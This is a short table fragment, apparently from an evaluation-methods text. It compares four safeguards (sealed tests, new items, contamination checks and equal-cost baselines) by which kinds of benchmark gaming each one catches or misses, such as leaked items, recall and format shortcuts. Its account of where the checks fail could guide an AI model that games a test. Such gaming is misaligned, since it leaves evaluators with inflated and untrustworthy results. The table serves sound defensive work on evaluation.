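| Sealed test | Catches it and keeps the optimiser from reading the test items | Misses items that leaked before the test was sealed | Misses shortcuts that also work on the sealed items |
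| New items | Catches it if both the seed and the tuned pipeline run on them | Catches it if the items are newer than the model's training data and equally difficult | Catches it only if the new items also change the format or conventions |
| Contamination check | Misses it | Catches copies or recall that the check can detect; misses many paraphrases | Misses it |
| Equal-cost baseline | Misses it unless both pipelines run on untouched items | Catches gains from extra attempts at recall if the baseline makes as many; misses the leak itself | Misses shortcuts, but shows how much of the gain comes from extra computing |
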